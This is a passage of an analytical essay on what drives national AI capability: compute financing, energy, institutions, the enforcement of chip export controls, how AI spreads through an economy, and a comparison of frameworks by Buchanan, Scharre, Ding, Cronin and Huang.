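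Much of this depended on Anthropic's suppliers. Broadcom, which profits when Google's chips sell, agreed to cover part of the losses on $30 billion of the chip debt if Anthropic stopped paying. Google gave similar support to the data centre loans. Lenders also provided $4.5 billion without Broadcom's protection but demanded 8.5% interest, compared with 5.75% on the largest protected portion. The difference doesn't reflect the guarantee alone, because the protected lenders also get their money back first.

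Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier computing. That seems right for Anthropic, but the finding is harder to extend to companies without soaring revenue or a supplier willing to guarantee their debts. The executives on The Information's panel may face a shortage of capital even while lenders compete to finance Anthropic. Money alone also could not have produced the five data centres. The developers brought sites that already had permits and large power connections, which Epoch AI counts among the scarce inputs.

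### Finance for countries without an AI industry

Governments in poorer countries have a different problem, because a first national data centre may have no paying customers to reassure a lender. In their Oxford paper on AI finance, Velasco and colleagues keep the triad's three inputs but argue that each needs different kinds of funding as it develops through three stages. At the foundation stage, a country uses public grants and low-interest loans to build basic infrastructure and research capacity. At the enhancement stage, clearer results make it possible to mix public and private money or to tie payments to performance. At the integration stage, proven systems can attract venture capital and commercial loans.

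Rwanda, for example, relied on cheap public loans and technical assistance for much of its digital infrastructure, and built its national data centre through a joint venture with Korea Telecom. For India's Aadhaar identity system, the World Bank released loan money only after the project met targets for data quality. In Brazil, a competition pays research teams once their algorithms detect illegal deforestation accurately enough. These cases illustrate the types of finance but don't test the sequence.

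They treat electricity as a running cost of compute and warn that data centres can strain local grids. A cheap loan for chips would be poor value where the power supply is unreliable. Some countries may do better to rent computing power from abroad, which avoids construction costs but makes them face unpredictable charges and depend on foreign companies.

Capital passes the shortage test less consistently than electricity. It isn't what limits Anthropic now, but it can limit smaller cloud companies and governments with little access to credit, and it could limit the leading companies too if investors lost confidence. Double counting is also a bigger problem for capital. Electricity overlaps only with compute, but money already spent shows up in the chips, the datasets and the researchers' work, so an index that added past investment to all three inputs would count much of it twice. Unspent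 money avoids this problem because it indicates what a company or country could build next.

Capital has its own policy tools, such as development loans, public guarantees and tax rules. They are less precise than the tools for electricity, because a subsidy for AI investment might go on chips, salaries or land. Where the supply of chips or grid connections is fixed in the short run, extra money may mostly raise their price. Specifying in advance what each loan or grant should pay for, as in the staged approach, partly avoids this.

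## The argument for institutions, and proposals for longer lists

A country can have chips, electricity, researchers and money and still get little from AI if its army can't buy the software or its companies don't reorganise around it. This is the case for counting institutions as a separate input. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger and Pentagon official now at the think tank CNAS, makes it in his book *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), which argues that data, computing power, talent and institutions will decide which country leads in AI.

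### Why Scharre dropped algorithms

Scharre starts from the same three inputs as Buchanan. In *Artificial Intelligence and Great Power Competition, With Paul Scharre*, a Council on Foreign Relations podcast interview about the book, he sets algorithms aside because they are hard to control. He says AI technology spreads so quickly that China was in many cases only a few months behind, so a competitive advantage has to come from data or hardware. He adds talent and institutions because someone has to turn those inputs into useful applications.

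Scharre's list serves a different purpose from Buchanan's triad. Buchanan wanted to explain what a machine learning system runs on, which has to include an algorithm. Scharre wanted to know who will win, and algorithms can't explain that if every competitor has them. This reason for leaving them out is weaker where a lab keeps its methods secret, since even a few months' lead may matter in a field that moves this fast.

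Scharre uses "institutions" to mean the organisations that affect how a country adopts and uses AI. His main evidence is military history. Americans invented the aeroplane, but by the Second World War this gave the US no meaningful advantage, because every great power had aircraft. The US and Japan worked out how to use them from carriers and changed naval warfare. Britain fell behind because of bureaucratic and cultural quarrels within its armed forces. The comparison is useful because all three countries had the same technology, though three navies are a small sample.

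Scharre sees a similar risk at the Pentagon. In a later interview with the Carnegie Council, he said that the Defense Department's share of the world's research and development spending had fallen from 36% in 1960 to 3%. The department once steered new technology by funding it, but now has to bring in AI from private companies through a slow purchasing system. He told the Council on Foreign Relations that one machine learning startup had to make a compliance officer one of its first hires. Its owners later sold it to General Dynamics, a defence contractor big enough to handle the paperwork.

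Scharre also cited estimates that AI received only about 1% of the US military budget. He blamed inertia and AI's commercial origins, but added that the most important military use of AI was still unclear. If so, some of the low spending may be reasonable caution rather than institutional failure.

### The replies to Scharre

In *Comment on Scharre*, Daniel Gross, who studies wartime innovation at Duke University, likens the four battlegrounds to the "resource-based view" of business strategy, in which a firm's advantage comes from the resources it controls. He objects that an army also has to make its resources work together. The US Army's Future Combat Systems and the Coast Guard's Deepwater programme both tried to combine many pieces of equipment into one "system of systems", and both failed because they were too complex. An AI-driven force might be even harder to integrate, with tens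 of thousands of sensors feeding computers that make decisions in microseconds.

Scharre does give institutions the role of combining data, compute and talent, so Gross's objection works better against the idea that institutions are a resource like chips. Suppose country A could get 100 units of military value from its AI but realises only 30% of it, while country B could get 60 and realises 60%. A ends up with 30 units and B with 36. An index that added a score for institutions to the scores for data, compute and talent could miss this, because a large enough lead in chips would offset any institutional weakness.

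Gross also thinks the most valuable military uses of AI may be away from the battlefield, in recruitment, maintenance and logistics. During the Gulf War, the US military used an AI tool to plan the movement of supplies and people. The tool reportedly saved as much money as DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had spent on AI research in 30 years. A tool like that fits into an existing routine, so a slow-moving institution may hinder it less.

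Divya Siddarth, who directs the Collective Intelligence Project, accepts many of Scharre's proposals in *Reimagining Democracy’s Defense* (2023) but says that a positive agenda for democracies may reveal "many more battlegrounds than the four". Buying software faster for the Pentagon would leave other problems unsolved. A few private companies control the most advanced models, workers may need support as AI changes their jobs, and citizens have few ways to weigh in on how their institutions use AI.

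These are good reasons to worry about what AI will do to a democracy, but Scharre's subject is competition with China, and they don't show that a country with concentrated markets or little public consent would fall behind. The two subjects do overlap in places. For example, Google stopped working on Project Maven, a Pentagon AI project, after its employees objected, and military leaders feared losing access to commercial AI. Scharre says that all the major technology companies now work with the military, so the damage seems to have been temporary.

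### Buchanan's three contests

By late 2025 Buchanan put as much weight on institutions as Scharre did. He told ChinaTalk that the US and China are competing to build the best models, to spread them around the world, and to adopt them for national security. Compute helps most with building the models. He said that even on the best defence of his own policy, a lead in compute only "buys us time", and that a country gets no credit for the lead if it wastes that time.

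Buchanan compared AI to the tank, which Britain and France invented during the First World War but didn't know how to use. Germany worked out how, and used tanks to advance across Europe at the start of the Second. Buchanan fears that American companies will invent the most capable AI but other countries' armed forces will make better use of it. He wants defence and intelligence agencies to redesign their work around each new model, as factory owners once had to rearrange their factories for electricity. He admitted that he had never worked in the Defense Department or an intelligence agency, and disclosed that he advises Anthropic and other AI companies.

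Germany led in military technology at the start of the Second World War, as Gross points out, but the US led by 1945 because it could mobilise the science, skilled people and factories it already had. A country with better institutions may win the first battles, but greater resources give its opponent time to learn from losing them. Gross thinks armed forces may need a crisis to change this much, and so advises building up all four of Scharre's resources beforehand. That advice assumes the next crisis will last long enough for the slower side to catch up.

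### Enforcing the chip controls

Governments also need competent institutions to keep a lead in compute. Export controls on chips work only if officials can find the subsidiaries and front companies that buyers use to get around them. Buchanan told ChinaTalk that the best argument against his policies, which he never heard, was that the US government isn't capable of enforcing them. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces the controls, is chronically underfunded.

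Buchanan rejected the argument. He said the government could and should do the job, and that it had probably hired more than a thousand people in 2023 and 2024 to build its capacity in AI policy. This is a weak answer, because those people went to many different agencies and he didn't say how many worked on export controls. He also conceded much of the objection by saying that he would have liked to strengthen enforcement.

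Better enforcement wouldn't have fixed every problem with the export controls, because some were flaws in the rules themselves. The interviewer, Jordan Schneider, complained that the US might list one Chinese chip factory and leave out another across the street, and said that exports of chipmaking equipment had doubled after the controls began. Buchanan wished that the government had acted earlier on high-bandwidth memory, a component of AI chips, and had used its 2023 test for restricted chips in 2022. State capacity therefore includes writing good rules as well as enforcing them.

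Enforcement fits inside the triad because it affects how much compute a rival gets. Military adoption is a condition of using AI. A single score for "institutions" would mix the two, although a government might be good at keeping chips from China and bad at using AI itself. Buchanan treated energy as another area of competition and said China was far ahead in producing it, which fits the figures on new generating capacity.

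### Inventing a technology and spreading it

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, makes a similar argument about whole economies. In *China's AI Implementation Gap*, he distinguishes a country's ability to produce new advances from its diffusion capacity, which is its ability to spread them across many industries. Diffusion matters especially for general-purpose technologies such as electricity and AI, which keep improving, have uses in most industries, and bring benefits only when the industries that adopt them also innovate themselves.

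Ding's main historical case is the US between 1870 and 1914. He argues that the US rose economically because almost every branch of American industry adapted machine tools to its own needs, not because Americans dominated invention in electricity or chemicals. The spread of manufacturing with interchangeable parts helped the US grow faster than Britain and Germany.

China looked weaker when judged by how widely AI had spread through its economy than when judged by its best models. More than 85% of US firms used cloud computing in 2018, over twice the Chinese rate, and the cloud is one of the main ways for companies to get AI. China's internet censorship and its rules on storing data within the country made some cloud services harder for small businesses to use. A government ministry estimated that the country was short of 5 million AI workers. But all this evidence dates from 2024 or earlier,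 and some of it predates ChatGPT, so it is a poor guide to how widely Chinese firms use AI now.

The people missing from Ding's account may be engineers rather than researchers. An engineer can adapt an existing model for a steelworks without knowing how to invent a better one. Countries therefore need talent to use AI as well as to develop it, and a country could have plenty of one kind of talent and little of the other.

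Ding's history is a good guide only if AI behaves like earlier general-purpose technologies such as electric motors, which did not design better versions of themselves. If AI is already speeding up research at Anthropic, as METR concluded, a leading developer could extend its lead before most companies have learned to use the previous model. Slow diffusion would still limit how much the wider economy gained.

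### Writing code and releasing software

In software, a large gain at one stage of work can shrink by the end. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer in the same week a year earlier. Autocomplete, interactive coding agents and autonomous agents together raised commits (the batches of changes that developers record) by 180%, projects by 50%, and releases of finished versions by only 30%.

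The comparison exaggerates the gap a little. Autonomous agents couldn't release software themselves, and the study didn't estimate any indirect effect they had on releases, so the 30% reflects only the other two kinds of tool. Those tools raised commits by about 140%, which is still far more than 30%.

Demirer and colleagues explain the gap with the elasticity of substitution, the same measure that Whitfill and Wu used for compute and researchers. They put it at about 0.25, which means that extra AI-assisted work is a poor substitute for the human effort needed at the next stage. In a simplified version of their model, with human effort held at 1, output at the next stage is

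$$y=\left(0.75\,x^{-3}+0.25\right)^{-1/3}$$

where $x$ is the amount of work arriving from the stage before. Doubling $x$ raises $y$ by about 43%. The stage after that gains only about 25%. However much work arrives, $y$ never rises above about 1.59, because people can review and test only so much. The estimate comes from autocomplete data alone, and Demirer and colleagues call their model highly stylised.

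App store data provide a rougher check. The number of new iPhone apps rose from 30,000 to 50,000 a month in early 2025 to about 100,000 a month by April 2026. Yet each month's new apps in 2025 got no more total use in their first three months than those in 2024. The share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings rose from about 79% to 86% during 2025. Many of the extra apps may have been poor, or users may not have had time to find the good ones.

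Some of the delay may come from how companies organise their work. In *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, Eastwood reports Demirer's view that companies still use workflows from before AI. Demirer suggests making teams smaller and moving resources to the later stages, such as releasing and maintaining software.

The study is only indirect evidence for Scharre's argument, though. It follows individual developers and leaves out software that companies build for internal use. It also doesn't compare organisations that use the same tools differently, as Scharre does with navies. The gap may narrow without reorganisation, since newer agents already do some of the work that comes after writing code.

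### Five lists compared

Some longer lists are older than the triad. Cronin's *The dynamic forces shaping AI* (2016) named data, compute, algorithms and talent four years before Buchanan's paper. Ding's *Deciphering China’s AI Dream* (2018) listed hardware, data, research and algorithms, and the commercial AI ecosystem. Ding put talent under algorithms, as Buchanan did, and government funding for AI companies under the commercial ecosystem.

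A more recent list comes from Jensen Huang, who has served as NVIDIA's chief executive. *AI Is a 5-Layer Cake* (Huang, 2026) stacks energy, chips, infrastructure, models and applications from bottom to top, with each layer depending on those below it.

| List | Year | Items | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cronin | 2016 | Data, compute, algorithms, talent | Which ingredient is scarcest? |
| Ding | 2018 | Hardware, data, research and algorithms, commercial ecosystem | How much AI potential does each country have? |
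| Buchanan | 2020 | Data, algorithms, compute | What does machine learning run on, and what can a government change? |
| Scharre | 2023 | Data, compute, talent, institutions | Which country will lead? |
| Huang | 2026 | Energy, chips, infrastructure, models, applications | What do companies and countries need to build? |

Huang's longer list adds only applications to the triad. Energy, chips and infrastructure are all parts of usable compute, and "models" covers both data and algorithms. Huang calls energy "the binding constraint", a claim with some support in the US, but his company sold chips and stood to gain if customers built more of the other layers. According to NVIDIA's *‘Largest Infrastructure Buildout in Human History’*, he told an audience at Davos that the economic benefit would ultimately come from applications, which puts him closer to Ding than his emphasis on power stations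 might suggest. His list has no layer for talent, although he says that electricians, plumbers and network technicians are in short supply.

Agreeing on a list of ingredients doesn't settle which one is scarce. In 2016 Cronin considered data the hardest ingredient to get, followed by talent, and described compute as a commodity that anyone with modest capital could rent. Four years later, Buchanan complained that policymakers still thought of compute that way. Cronin had expected the order of scarcity to change, but a longer list would not have helped anyone predict how.

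A list of measurable items at least lets an analyst test a claim. Ding turned his four drivers into an index of each country's share of world AI capability, which gave the US 33 points and China 17 in 2018. China led only in data. The two countries would have been level only if data had counted more than four times as much as each of the other drivers, so anyone who thought data made China the leader had to defend that weight. Ding warned that the index was a first attempt and relied on whatever figures were available for both countries.

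Scharre's list would be harder to test this way because institutions have no obvious unit. An analyst could measure procurement delays or the share of a budget spent on AI, but a fast purchase can be a bad one. The word is also too broad, since it covers AI labs, air forces and export-control offices, and a reform that helps one may do nothing for the others. If a list includes everything that affects the outcome, it is hard to justify stopping at four items, and Siddarth's additions would be as reasonable as Scharre's.

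The longer list draws attention to problems that more chips won't solve. Changing the Pentagon's purchasing rules or the Bureau of Industry and Security's budget produces no data, algorithms or compute, so institutions pass the lever test easily. They pass the shortage test when the outcome is military advantage or finished software. The same may hold for AI funds in poorer countries, if the Oxford researchers are right that a fund's design matters more than its size. The case is weaker for the capabilities of the best models, because slow adoption at the Pentagon doesn't affect them. The lab is the organisation that matters there, and much of its skill already shows up in its algorithms and in how well it uses its compute.
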